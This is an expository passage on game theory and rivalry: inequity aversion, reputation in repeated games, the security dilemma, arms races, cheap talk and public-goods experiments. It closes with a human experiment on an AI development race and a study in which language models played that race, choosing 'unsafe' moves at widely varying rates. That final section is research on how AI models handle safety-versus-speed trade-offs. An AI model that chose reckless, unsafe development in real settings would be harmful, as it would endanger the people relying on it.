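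Selfish people can also set the outcome by making it pointless for others to refuse a low offer. Fehr and Schmidt analyse a game where one person offers a share of a sum of money to several others, and a random draw picks the winner from those who accept. If everyone refuses, nobody gets anything. Someone with an *α* of 0.8 and a *β* of 0.7 who faces the proposer alone would turn down any share below about 31 per cent, preferring nothing for both to such an unequal split. Five such people could hold out together for up to 21 per cent if each expected the rest to refuse. But if one of the five is selfish and will accept anything, the others can't prevent an unequal split. Refusing would only remove their own chance of winning, so they accept too, and the proposer can offer next to nothing.

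### How punishment reverses the result

The givers in the group of four could respond to the selfish member only by no longer giving, which also hurt the people who were still giving. Fehr and Schmidt then add a second stage, where everyone sees who gave what and can pay to take money away from particular members.

Suppose a member can spend 0.2 coins to destroy one coin belonging to another member. The selfish member keeps all 10 coins and ends the first stage with 25, while the three givers have 15 each. Each giver then spends about 0.7 coins to destroy about 3.6 of the selfish member's coins, which leaves all four with about 14.3. The selfish member would have had 20 by giving, so giving is the better choice, and the others never have to punish.

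Threats like this work only if the givers would carry them out. Punishing costs them money, but it also closes the gap between them and the selfish member, which they value. With the same *α* and *β*, three givers are willing to punish as long as destroying a coin costs them less than a third of a coin. If it costs less than about 0.15 of a coin, one fair-minded giver can make the threat credible alone and get the three selfish members of a group of four to give. Without punishment, one selfish member could stop the other three from giving, even if they were all fair-minded.

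Dislike of being behind is part of the reason givers quit when they have no way to punish, but it also makes them willing to punish when they can. People who hate being taken advantage of therefore weaken a group or protect it, depending on whether its members can punish.

Fehr and Schmidt use the results of bargaining experiments to estimate how common different attitudes to inequality are. Based on these estimates, the chance that four randomly chosen people all care enough about fairness to keep giving in a typical game without punishment is under 3 per cent. In a game with cheap punishment, the chance that a group of four contains enough people willing to enforce giving is about 61 per cent. These calculations are rough, but they broadly fit how laboratory groups behave.

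Punishment does not guarantee cooperation. An equilibrium in which nobody gives still exists, and Fehr and Schmidt can only argue that people would naturally settle on full giving because it is equal and best for everyone. They also expect cooperation to fail, even with punishment, if some members benefit from the common pot much more than others. Punishment also requires someone who can hurt the offender without losing much themselves, which Schmookler's tribes could not do against an aggressor with better weapons.

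Selfish people may also cooperate if they have to move first. In the prisoner's dilemma with 5, 3, 1 and 0 coins, a player with an *α* of 0.8 and a *β* of 0.7 is a conditional cooperator. Against a cooperator, this player values cooperating at 3 and defecting at only 1.5, because being 5 coins ahead reduces the value by 3.5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −4 and defecting is worth 1. If a selfish opponent chooses at the same time, both defect. But if the selfish opponent has to choose first and knows who will respond, both cooperate, because the opponent gets 3 coins by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

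### A small chance of meeting a reciprocator

That selfish opponent knew they were dealing with a conditional cooperator. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that when two players meet many times, even a slight suspicion that the other is a conditional cooperator can lead a selfish player to cooperate.

Suppose two selfish players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 1,000 times. In the last round, both defect because there is no later round in which the other could retaliate. Nothing they do in round 999 can change that, so they defect then as well. The same reasoning carries back to the first round, so they defect all 1,000 times. They get 1,000 coins each, when they could have had 3,000 each by always cooperating.

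Now suppose one player, Column, thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other, Row, always plays tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the opponent did in the round before. Row is in fact selfish and can do anything. This small doubt changes what both should do:

1. If Row ever defects after Column has cooperated, Column learns that Row is selfish. The backward reasoning then applies, and both defect for the rest of the game.
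2. Column can try cooperating until Row first defects. Compared with mutual defection, this risks a loss of 1 coin, once. If Row does play tit-for-tat, it gains 2 coins in every round. With 100 rounds left, the average gain is at least 9 coins, so Column has a good reason to look for cooperation.
3. Row can imitate a tit-for-tat player and will then do almost as well as Column, with a difference of at most a few coins over the whole game. By defecting, Row could gain 2 extra coins in the current round but would lose all the later rounds of cooperation.

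Row therefore imitates tit-for-tat as long as enough rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. If the players also avoid any equilibrium that another equilibrium would improve on, they cooperate until the game is nearly over. With these payoffs, any defection comes in roughly the last 120 rounds if the doubt is 5 per cent, and in roughly the last 600 if it is 1 per cent. Even with the smaller doubt, players would cooperate in about 94 per cent of the rounds of a 10,000-round game. These limits are loose, so cooperation could last longer.

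Here a strategic player imitates a restrained player who may not exist. This can work even if Column isn't fooled. Suppose Column knows that Row is selfish, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row keeps imitating tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column acts deceived because doing so benefits Column too. Kreps and colleagues show that cooperation can continue under further layers of such uncertainty, as long as Row's selfishness is not common knowledge (both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end). Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory in an experiment and found that it predicted behaviour well.

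The result depends on what kind of player Column suspects Row might be. A tit-for-tat player rewards cooperation and punishes defection, so if Column suspects Row is one, Column has a reason to cooperate and Row has a reason to protect that reputation. Kreps and colleagues also consider a player who enjoys mutual cooperation enough to prefer it to defecting while the other player cooperates. If only one player might be like this, two selfish players still defect throughout. If each thinks the other might be, they may cooperate for a long time or not at all, because each will cooperate only if they expect the other to.

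Doubt about the length of the game can also help players cooperate, though it narrows down the outcome even less. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. The same departure also allows almost any other outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure alone, including mutual defection. But some doubts discourage cooperation. For instance, a state that sees even a small chance that its neighbour is aggressive may arm, although both would have preferred to stay unarmed.

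## How fear of a strategic rival can start a race

The second premise of the argument is that at least one actor is strategic, or that the others fear it is. Fear alone can be enough to start a race. If two neighbours arm out of fear, each will treat the other's weapons as proof that its suspicion was right.

Thomas Hobbes described this kind of fear in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651). He listed three causes of quarrel among people with no common power over them: competition, diffidence (distrust of others) and glory. Competition makes them attack for gain, diffidence for safety, and glory for reputation. Hobbes thought the most reasonable protection for a distrustful person was "anticipation", which meant overpowering other people before they could become a danger.

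In *Unravelling into war*, Schaefer and Sohn (2021) point out that Hobbes describes both people who "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds" and people who enjoy conquest for its own sake. The philosopher Gregory Kavka called the first group moderates and the second dominators. Dominators gain by attacking even a peaceful neighbour, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but moderates have the preferences of a stag hunter. They would rather be left alone and attack only because they fear being attacked.

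Scholars disagree about how many dominators it takes to start a war. Vanderschraaf (2006), in *War or peace?*, simulated a population whose members learn from experience whether to attack. Even a tiny share of dominators drew the moderates into war, but there was no war without dominators. Chung (2015), in *Hobbes's State of Nature*, found that war follows if dominators are common enough or if people value their lives highly enough. Schaefer and Sohn object that Hobbes arrives at war before he mentions anyone who loves conquest. In their model, war breaks out without dominators, but only because people care how their possessions compare with others' and don't know how strongly others feel about this. If everyone were a moderate and everyone knew it, they would be in an ordinary stag hunt, where peace is an equilibrium.

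### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950 and argued that the dilemma leads groups with no authority above them to keep gathering power in response to one another.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts the security of states with safety at home. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. States have fewer ways to protect themselves without threatening others. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that strong could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

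The problem is worse when governments don't recognise it. A government that assumes everyone knows its weapons are defensive will take a neighbour's alarm as a sign of bad intentions. Jervis quotes the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, who told a 1949 Senate hearing that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. But Jervis warns that people who know about the security dilemma may mistake a real aggressor for a frightened neighbour, as the British did with Hitler.

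Fear can also make people overlook the peaceful option. In 1903, a British army officer considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. Since letting Russia build alone was the worst of the three, he favoured building. Jervis notes that the officer never considered that neither country might build.

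According to Jervis, two conditions determine how dangerous the dilemma is. One is whether attack is easier than defence. Suppose a state adds 10 units of arms, and its rival can offset each unit with half a unit of its own. The rival adds 5, the first state responds with 2.5, and the additions keep shrinking, for a combined total of about 20. If offsetting each unit takes one and a half units instead, the responses grow to 15, 22.5 and so on, and stop only when one state runs out of money.

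When attack is easier than defence, striking first may bring an advantage, so a state that fears war has a reason to start one. Leaders act on their beliefs about which is easier, and in 1914 they wrongly believed it was attack. There is no real defence against nuclear weapons, but Jervis argues that they have much the same effect as a strong defence, because a state that can still retaliate after an attack has little need to strike first or match every weapon its rival builds.

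The other condition is whether defensive arms look different from offensive ones. If they do, a peaceful state can buy only the defensive kind, and its neighbours can see this. They will also have some warning if it later prepares to attack.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Arms look the same** | Preparing to defend looks like preparing to attack, and waiting is dangerous | New arms still alarm the neighbours, but the neighbours can offset them cheaply |
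| **Arms look different** | Peaceful states can recognise one another, but may find defence so expensive that they buy offensive arms anyway | Peaceful states can protect themselves without threatening anyone |

### How much trust restraint requires

The stag hunter in the earlier example needed to be at least two-thirds sure that the partner would cooperate. That threshold is the loss from trusting a defector (2) divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from distrusting a cooperator (1), or 2/(2 + 1).

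The threshold would rise to 8/9 if the loss from trusting a defector were 8 instead of 2, and fall to 1/3 if the loss were 0.5. Jervis makes the same point about a hunter who will starve unless he eats today, and so may chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A state that could survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its neighbours do, and because it needs fewer weapons in the meantime, it alarms them less.

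A moderate also has to guess whether other moderates will trust it. Suppose a fifth of a state's possible rivals are dominators. If all the rest cooperate, the state has an 80 per cent chance of meeting a cooperator, which is high enough for it to cooperate too. But if it expects one in five of the moderates to arm out of fear, the chance falls to 64 per cent, and the state should arm. The other moderates can work this out too, which gives them a further reason to arm.

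### How a small fear spreads

Thomas Schelling used a story to illustrate how fear of a rival can start a fight. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or may think the householder expects *him* to shoot, and so on, until one of them fires.

The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, worked out when this kind of reasoning makes an arms race certain. In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of arming, *c*, but not its rival's. The cost can include political or moral objections as well as money. Here is a simplified version, showing one government's payoffs:

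| | Rival stays unarmed | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay unarmed** | 0 | −1 |
| **Arm** | 0.1 − *c* | −*c* |

Arming against an unarmed rival brings a gain of 0.1, and arming against an armed one avoids a loss of 1. If *p* is the chance that the rival arms and *c* is the cost of arming, then arming is worth 0.1(1 − *p*) − *c* on average and staying unarmed is worth −*p*. A government should therefore arm if *c* is below 0.1 + 0.9*p*.

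Suppose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The reasoning then goes like this:

1. A government with a cost below 0.1 arms whatever its rival does. These are the dominators, and they make up a tenth of all governments.
2. Everyone else therefore faces at least a 10 per cent chance that the rival will arm. At that level of risk, any government with a cost below 0.19 should arm.
3. The chance of facing an armed rival is now at least 19 per cent, so any government with a cost below 0.271 should arm.
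4. After *n* rounds, the share that arms is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. It passes half in the seventh round and 90 per cent in the twenty-second, and it approaches 100 per cent.

The governments go through this reasoning before either builds a weapon. Both then arm, at an average cost of 0.5 each, although the cost would have been 0 if both had stayed unarmed. Even the dominators do worse than under mutual restraint, because they pay for weapons and gain no lead. In 81 per cent of pairs, neither government is a dominator, so an observer who sees two governments racing can't conclude that either wanted an advantage.

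If the gain from arming alone is 0.01 instead of 0.1, only 1 per cent of governments are dominators, yet the reasoning still ends with everyone armed. However, it takes 69 rounds to reach half of the governments, and one with a cost of 0.5 that stopped reasoning after three or four rounds would stay unarmed. The result requires governments to follow the reasoning to its end and to expect their rivals to do the same.

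It also depends on how costs are distributed. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 1.2, the process stops when a third of governments have armed:

| Rounds of reasoning | Share arming, costs from 0 to 1 | Share arming, costs from 0 to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 19% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 19.3% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 31.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 33.3% |

With the wider range, one government in six has a cost above 1 and would rather suffer the loss than arm. Those governments never follow, and because everyone knows that some rivals are like this, many others can hold back too. Baliga and Sjöström exclude such governments by assuming that everyone would rather arm than face an armed rival unarmed. Even so, the process can stop early in their model if governments with low costs are rare enough. For example, if costs again run from 0 to 1 but the share of governments below any cost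 *c* is *c*², 1 per cent of governments are dominators, and the process can stop with only about 1.2 per cent armed because each round adds so few. Everyone arming is still an equilibrium, so a race could still happen, but it is no longer inevitable.

Under Baliga and Sjöström's general rule, the race is certain if, for every possible cost of arming *c*, the share of governments with a lower cost is at least *c* divided by the loss from being unarmed. This holds however small the gain from arming alone. If the condition fails for even one cost, peace becomes possible when that gain is small enough.

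The race also requires distrust on both sides. Suppose each government's cost of arming is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, but everyone knows that one government's cost is 0.5. That government believes there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is a dominator, which is too small to justify arming. If the rival isn't a dominator, it can work this out and stay unarmed too.

Fear of an armed rival can also make a state back down. Jervis notes that if war is destructive enough to be the worst outcome for both sides, they are playing chicken. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) finds that aggression is a strategic complement when conflict does little harm and moving first is a large advantage. Otherwise it is a strategic substitute, so a state that expects aggression has less reason to be aggressive itself.

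### When talk can prevent the race

The governments in the 2004 model could talk before deciding whether to arm. But without a court to enforce it, economists call even a treaty "cheap talk", because any government can sign one and none is bound by it. Every government, even one that plans to arm, wants its rival to stay unarmed, so all of them have a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the obvious arrangement, where tougher governments admit to being tough and the others say they are peaceful, leaves the race just as certain as before.

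They found a stranger arrangement that works. It divides governments into three groups by their cost of arming. "Very tough" governments have the lowest costs and include all the dominators, "fairly tough" ones have somewhat higher costs, and "normal" ones have the highest. The fairly tough say "Hawk", and everyone else says "Dove". What happens next depends on the two messages:

- After two hawks, neither arms.
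- After a hawk and a dove, both arm.
- After two doves, normal governments stay unarmed and very tough ones arm.

If two governments both say "Hawk", the result is peace, because only fairly tough governments say it. Each therefore knows that the other is not a dominator and will hold back if its rival does. Fairly tough governments care most about matching whatever the rival does, and saying "Hawk" guarantees that they will. Very tough governments say "Dove" because this makes the rival least likely to arm. Normal governments say it for the same reason, and they accept some risk of being deceived because very tough governments are rare.

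For example, suppose the cost of arming is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the loss from being the only unarmed side is 2 and the gain from being the only armed side is 0.01. If the governments cannot talk first, both always arm. If they can, about 7 per cent of governments are very tough, 11 per cent are fairly tough and the rest are normal. Neither side arms in about 68 per cent of meetings, and both arm in about 21 per cent. In the remaining meetings, a very tough government arms against a normal one that believed what it said. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of a race approaches zero as the gain from arming alone approaches zero.

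This peace always leaves some room for deception. A dominator who admitted to being one would prompt the rival to arm, so if talk sometimes keeps the peace, dominators can also use it to exploit someone. Baliga and Sjöström's historical example is Hitler, who signed treaties he did not intend to keep. There is also always an equilibrium where everyone ignores the messages and the race goes ahead. If striking first gives a large enough advantage, most governments will want to attack even a peaceful rival, and talk won't help.

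### Costly signals and changing intentions

A peaceful state can also prove its intentions by doing something that an aggressor would be unwilling to do. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled this in 1997 with "greedy" states that want war and "security seekers" that want peace. As Baliga and Sjöström describe his model, a state's early decisions about arms can show its rival which kind it is. The states come in separate kinds with no range between them, so a small fear doesn't spread from one kind to the next. If greedy states are rare enough, security seekers have no reason to arm.

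An aggressor has to lose more by sending the signal than a peaceful state does. With the stag hunt payoffs, a peaceful state that wins its rival's trust gets 4 instead of 2, a gain of 2. An aggressor with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs gets 5 instead of 1, a gain of 4. If either state would lose 3 by scrapping some weapons, only the aggressor would find it worthwhile. With a useful signal, the peaceful state would lose less than 2 and the aggressor more than 4. Scrapping landing craft might qualify, because a state that plans no invasion hardly needs them. Such signals are easier to find when offensive and defensive arms look different.

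Jervis suggests two other ways to build trust. Inspection can relieve immediate worries and give warning of later ones. States can also split a large exchange into small steps, so each side risks little at a time and can check whether the other has kept its word before continuing.

Realists, who hold that states must rely on their own power because no one else will protect them, reply that a signal reveals only present intentions. Jervis accepts much of this. Leaders change their minds, new leaders replace them, and no government can bind its successors. He writes that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that a peaceful state will stay peaceful.

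This matters more when a decision to stay unarmed takes longer to reverse. Suppose a state is certain that its neighbour is peaceful today, but sees a 2 per cent chance each year that the neighbour will turn permanently aggressive. It can then be only about 65 per cent confident that the neighbour will still be peaceful in 21 years, just below the two-thirds that the stag hunt requires. If the state needed 21 years to rebuild its defences, it would have reason to keep them now. If it could rebuild them within a year of the first warning, it would only need to be confident about that year, and 98 per cent is more than enough.

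## How people respond to selfish opponents in experiments

While models of rivalry predict what people with certain preferences would do, experimenters have observed how people actually respond to an opponent who won't cooperate, usually in a laboratory with small sums of money at stake.

Kelley and Stahelski (1970) argued in *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others* that competitors believe others are all competitive, while cooperators believe that people vary. Drawing on earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments, they suggested that this difference could arise because a cooperator paired with a competitor soon starts to compete as well, so the competitor rarely sees anyone cooperate.

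Suppose a competitor defects in all ten rounds against each of ten partners who play tit-for-tat. Each partner cooperates once and then defects nine times, so the competitor sees defection in 90 rounds out of 100. The competitor can predict these people's behaviour quite well but is wrong about them, because they would have cooperated throughout with a cooperator. This account assumes that cooperators and competitors are two stable types of people. Bixenstine, Lowenfeld and Englehart (1981) noted in *Role enactment versus typology* that earlier tests had left its validity in some doubt.

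### Conditional cooperators and free riders

Someone who turns competitive in a repeated game may only be trying to teach the other player a lesson. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, removed that motive by having people play once. They put 44 students at the University of Zurich, none studying economics, into groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project, which paid every group member 0.4 tokens for each token put in. A student therefore lost 0.6 tokens, on balance, for each token contributed.

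Each student chose an amount to give without knowing what the others would do. They also filled in a table of how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A random draw then picked one member of each group to give according to their table, while the other three gave the amounts they had chosen, so any entry in the table could cost real money. The students also had no reputation to protect.

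Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Four of them matched the others exactly, but most gave somewhat less. Another 13 gave nothing, however much the others gave. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more, and the remaining three followed none of these patterns.

If 30 per cent of people are free riders, about three in four randomly formed groups of four will contain at least one. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that this mixture of free riders and conditional cooperators, who give more when others do, explains why giving usually declines when groups play repeatedly. Suppose each conditional cooperator gives 10 tokens in the first round, then 90 per cent of the other three members' average from the previous round. Four such people would still be giving about 3.9 tokens each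 in the tenth round. If a free rider replaced one of them, the other three would be giving about 0.1 tokens each by then.

The free rider speeds up the decline in giving, but giving falls even without one because each person wants to give slightly less than the rest. Fischbacher and Gächter later concluded in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (2009) that this preference drives the decline.

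### One selfish member

de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014), in *One bad apple?*, controlled how many selfish people were in each group, which most experiments leave to chance. They used a contribution table like the Zurich one to identify selfish people and conditional cooperators, then formed groups with different numbers of each. Groups with more selfish members did worse, partly because those members gave less and partly because the conditional cooperators gave less in response. This response grew with the number of selfish members.

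An early draft of the study, *One Bad Apple* (de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel, 2009), describes 102 people in groups of three who played 15 rounds. Each had 20 tokens per round, and each token given returned half a token to every member. Some groups knew how many of each type they contained. The average contributions in the first round were:

| Group members | Members knew the mix | Members did not know |
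|---|---|---|
| Three selfish | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| Two selfish, one conditional cooperator | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| One selfish, two conditional cooperators | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Three conditional cooperators | 16.0 | 9.5 |

In groups that knew they had one selfish member, the average contribution was 9.1. Even if that member gave nothing, the other two averaged only about 13.6, compared with 16 in groups of three conditional cooperators. They held back before they saw the selfish member do anything, much as a state might arm because it fears its neighbour. But the figure of 16 comes from only nine people, and in the published version de Oliveira and colleagues concluded that knowing the group's makeup did not affect their results.

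The damage was gradual, and groups with one selfish member still began by giving over 40 per cent of their tokens. In the Fehr-Schmidt model, with the same feelings about inequality as in the earlier examples, one selfish member would stop all giving in such a group. The selfish people also gave more than they had said they would, perhaps to keep the others giving, as a selfish player does when imitating tit-for-tat.

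Giving declined even in groups made up only of conditional cooperators. In the draft, de Oliveira and colleagues attribute this to disappointment, because people cut their giving when others gave less than expected and raised it only marginally when others gave more. But the two effects were similar, with a cut of about 0.07 tokens for each token below expectations and an increase of about 0.05 for each token above, so this is weak evidence that people react more strongly to bad news.

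### Names, lessons and expectations

Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The name of the game*, changed a game's name but not its payoffs. Stanford undergraduates and Israeli pilots played a prisoner's dilemma over several rounds. Half of each group played it as the Wall Street Game and half as the Community Game. The name had a large effect on how often people cooperated, both in the first round and overall.

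People who predicted the players' choices greatly underestimated the effect of the name. Their predictions based on the players' reputations also failed to distinguish cooperators from defectors. A name may change what players expect of each other or what they think is appropriate, even though it cannot change how much money they get from defecting. A change in expectations alone would be enough to change the choices of conditional cooperators.

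Economics students spend years studying models of self-interested people, which may also affect what they expect. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) found that economics majors were significantly more likely than other students to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, as Etzioni (2015) recounts. Etzioni also describes an experiment by Carter and Irons in which one student proposed how to divide some money and another could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Economics students were much more likely than others to offer only a small share.

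These comparisons don't show that the courses made anyone selfish. As Frank and colleagues point out, people who are already more self-interested may choose to study economics. A better test would measure the same students before and after a course and compare any change with the change among similar students taking another subject.

Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, accept that economics students appear less cooperative in what they say and how they play games, but want readers to judge economists by what they do. In their reply, *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?*, Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1996) concede that the field experiments and classroom surveys are ambiguous. But they argue that economics training encourages people to see others as mainly self-interested, that people with this view expect others to defect, and that people who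 expect defection overwhelmingly defect themselves.

People who defect because they expect the other player to defect are more like conditional cooperators than selfish people, who would defect whatever they expected. But the choice may come before the expectation, since someone who intends to defect may find it comforting to believe that the other player will too.

### An AI race between strangers

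Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to a rival who takes risks to get ahead. They recruited 471 people online; 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Each participant played a company racing one anonymous competitor for "technological supremacy".

In each round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move at the same time. A safe move took the company one step forward and carried no risk. An unsafe move took it one and a half steps forward and earned more points, but raised the chance of a setback at the end. Each player earned 1 point if both chose the safe move and 2 points if both chose the unsafe one. If only one player chose the unsafe move, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6.

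The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on there was a 20 per cent chance after each round that it would end, so the average length was nine rounds. The player who was further ahead won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of the player's moves that were unsafe. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who had made unsafe moves in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent chance of a setback. Fernández Domingos and Han used maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 per cent.

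If two players both make the safe move in all nine rounds, they tie and each gets 50 + 9 = 59 points. If both always make the unsafe move, they also tie, and each has 50 + 18 = 68 points but may lose them all. At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the 68 points are worth 68 × 0.9 = 61.2 on average, slightly more than 59. At 60 per cent they are worth 27.2, and at 90 per cent only 6.8. Mutual safety is better on average once the maximum risk passes about 13 per cent.

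The same calculation for players who choose differently shows which game each version resembles:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

At 10 per cent, players who race do not end up worse off than if both had held back, so the argument's conclusion is false. At 60 per cent, a player should play safe only if they are at least 68 per cent sure that their rival will too. At 90 per cent, they need to be only 3 per cent sure.

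The participants could change their move in every round, which makes it harder for both players to stay safe. If a rival is certain to play safe in every round, a single unsafe move wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that move carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback and earns an average of about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe.

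Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that always playing safe was never an equilibrium. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium was for both players to start safe and then copy each other's last move. A player who does this against a rival who is always unsafe stays half a step behind and loses the race, but can't suffer a setback. The loser averages 16.6 points and the winner 11.8.

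### What the players did

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict their moves. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, 55.8 per cent of moves were unsafe at the lower maximum risk and 56.4 per cent at the higher, even though the higher risk made unsafe play much less rewarding.

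The researchers added the 10 per cent version after people did not behave as their model predicted. In that version, 64.0 per cent of moves were unsafe. But its participants took part later than the others, and 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. The difference in unsafe moves is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for participants' backgrounds and attitudes to risk.

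Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that players tended to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. For a player who has just made a safe move and would otherwise be equally likely to make either move next, an unsafe last move by the opponent raises the chance of an unsafe move from 50 to about 65 per cent. In the kind of model they had registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others in general, the chance rises only to about 57 per cent, and the effect narrowly misses the usual standard of significance.

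The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just made safe moves, being a step further ahead cut the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant (p = 0.048). It was not significant when the analysis ignored players' opening moves (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe opponent, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to make another. Players get ahead by making unsafe moves, so it is hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the habits of those players.

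Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that none of this establishes that one player's unsafe move caused the other's. They could test that by pairing people with a computer that makes unsafe moves at random. Everyone in the experiment also had a rival, so we can't tell how people would have behaved without competition. The instructions described a contest for supremacy, and that wording may have affected behavior too, as calling a game Wall Street did.

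The experiment also differed from the usual worry about AI in that a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. If the hazard were shared, a safe player could suffer from the other's unsafe moves and so would have less to gain from holding back alone.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the same game. Each model played against itself, and the researchers compared its first five rounds with those of the human participants.

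| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models on average. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe moves nearly every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, following the payoffs more closely than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted all the games by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. The human games included all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 followed one of two.

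They also measured how much an opponent's last move helped predict a player's next move. It accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for humans, 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 4 per cent for GPT-5-nano. The 43 per cent for Claude Opus 5 is misleading, because the two copies were both reacting to the same risk level and would have made matching moves even if they had ignored each other.

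The prompt's description of the company executive's attitude to risk had a much larger effect. Changing it from the most cautious to the most daring raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's score in this game is therefore weak evidence of how it would act under other instructions. Among humans, attitudes to risk had almost no relation to play.

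It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Because each model played only against itself, the experiment also cannot show whether a cautious model would follow a reckless one.

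### From small stakes to states and firms

The players in these experiments had little money at stake. The students in Zurich earned about $21 on average, and the prize in the AI race was £2. Larger prizes do not seem to eliminate cooperation. On the American television show *Friend or Foe?*, two contestants who had built up money together each secretly chose "Friend" or "Foe". According to Matthew White and his coauthors, the two split the money if both chose Friend, a contestant who alone chose Foe took all of it, and neither got anything if both chose Foe.

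*Friend or Foe?* (List, 2006) studied 117 games from the same show. In nearly a quarter of them, both contestants chose Foe, and these pairs lost almost $100,000 in total, or more than $3,000 a game. A contestant who expects the other to choose Foe will get nothing either way, so choosing Foe in response doesn't protect their winnings. Some contestants may have chosen Foe out of spite, and others because they hoped to be the only one to do so.

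Raising the stakes doesn't change some parts of the argument. If every payoff in the earlier stag hunt were a million times larger, a hunter would still need to be two-thirds sure that the partner would hunt the stag. But guilt may not grow in proportion to the payoffs. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a player had no reason to betray a partner if doing so caused slightly more than 2 units of guilt. If the payoffs were a thousand times larger, the guilt would have to exceed 2,000 units.

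Nobody in these experiments faced ruin, so the experiments cannot test the fourth premise, that the loss from restraint is too great to bear. Most of the players were also strangers who could not talk, make alliances or walk away. Governments and firms often know their rivals well and can do all three. Their leaders act for other people, may have reached their positions by being competitive, and make many decisions with colleagues. The finding that half of a group of Zurich students were conditional cooperators is therefore not good evidence that half of these leaders are.

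The experiments show that people may follow a selfish opponent even when they gain little or nothing by it. In Zurich, a student saved 0.6 tokens by withholding one, however much the others gave. The conditional cooperators still withheld more when the others gave less, although each token they gave would have lost them the same amount. So when a government or a firm copies a ruthless rival, the copying alone is not evidence that it was forced to.

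## Answers to a strategic rival other than imitation

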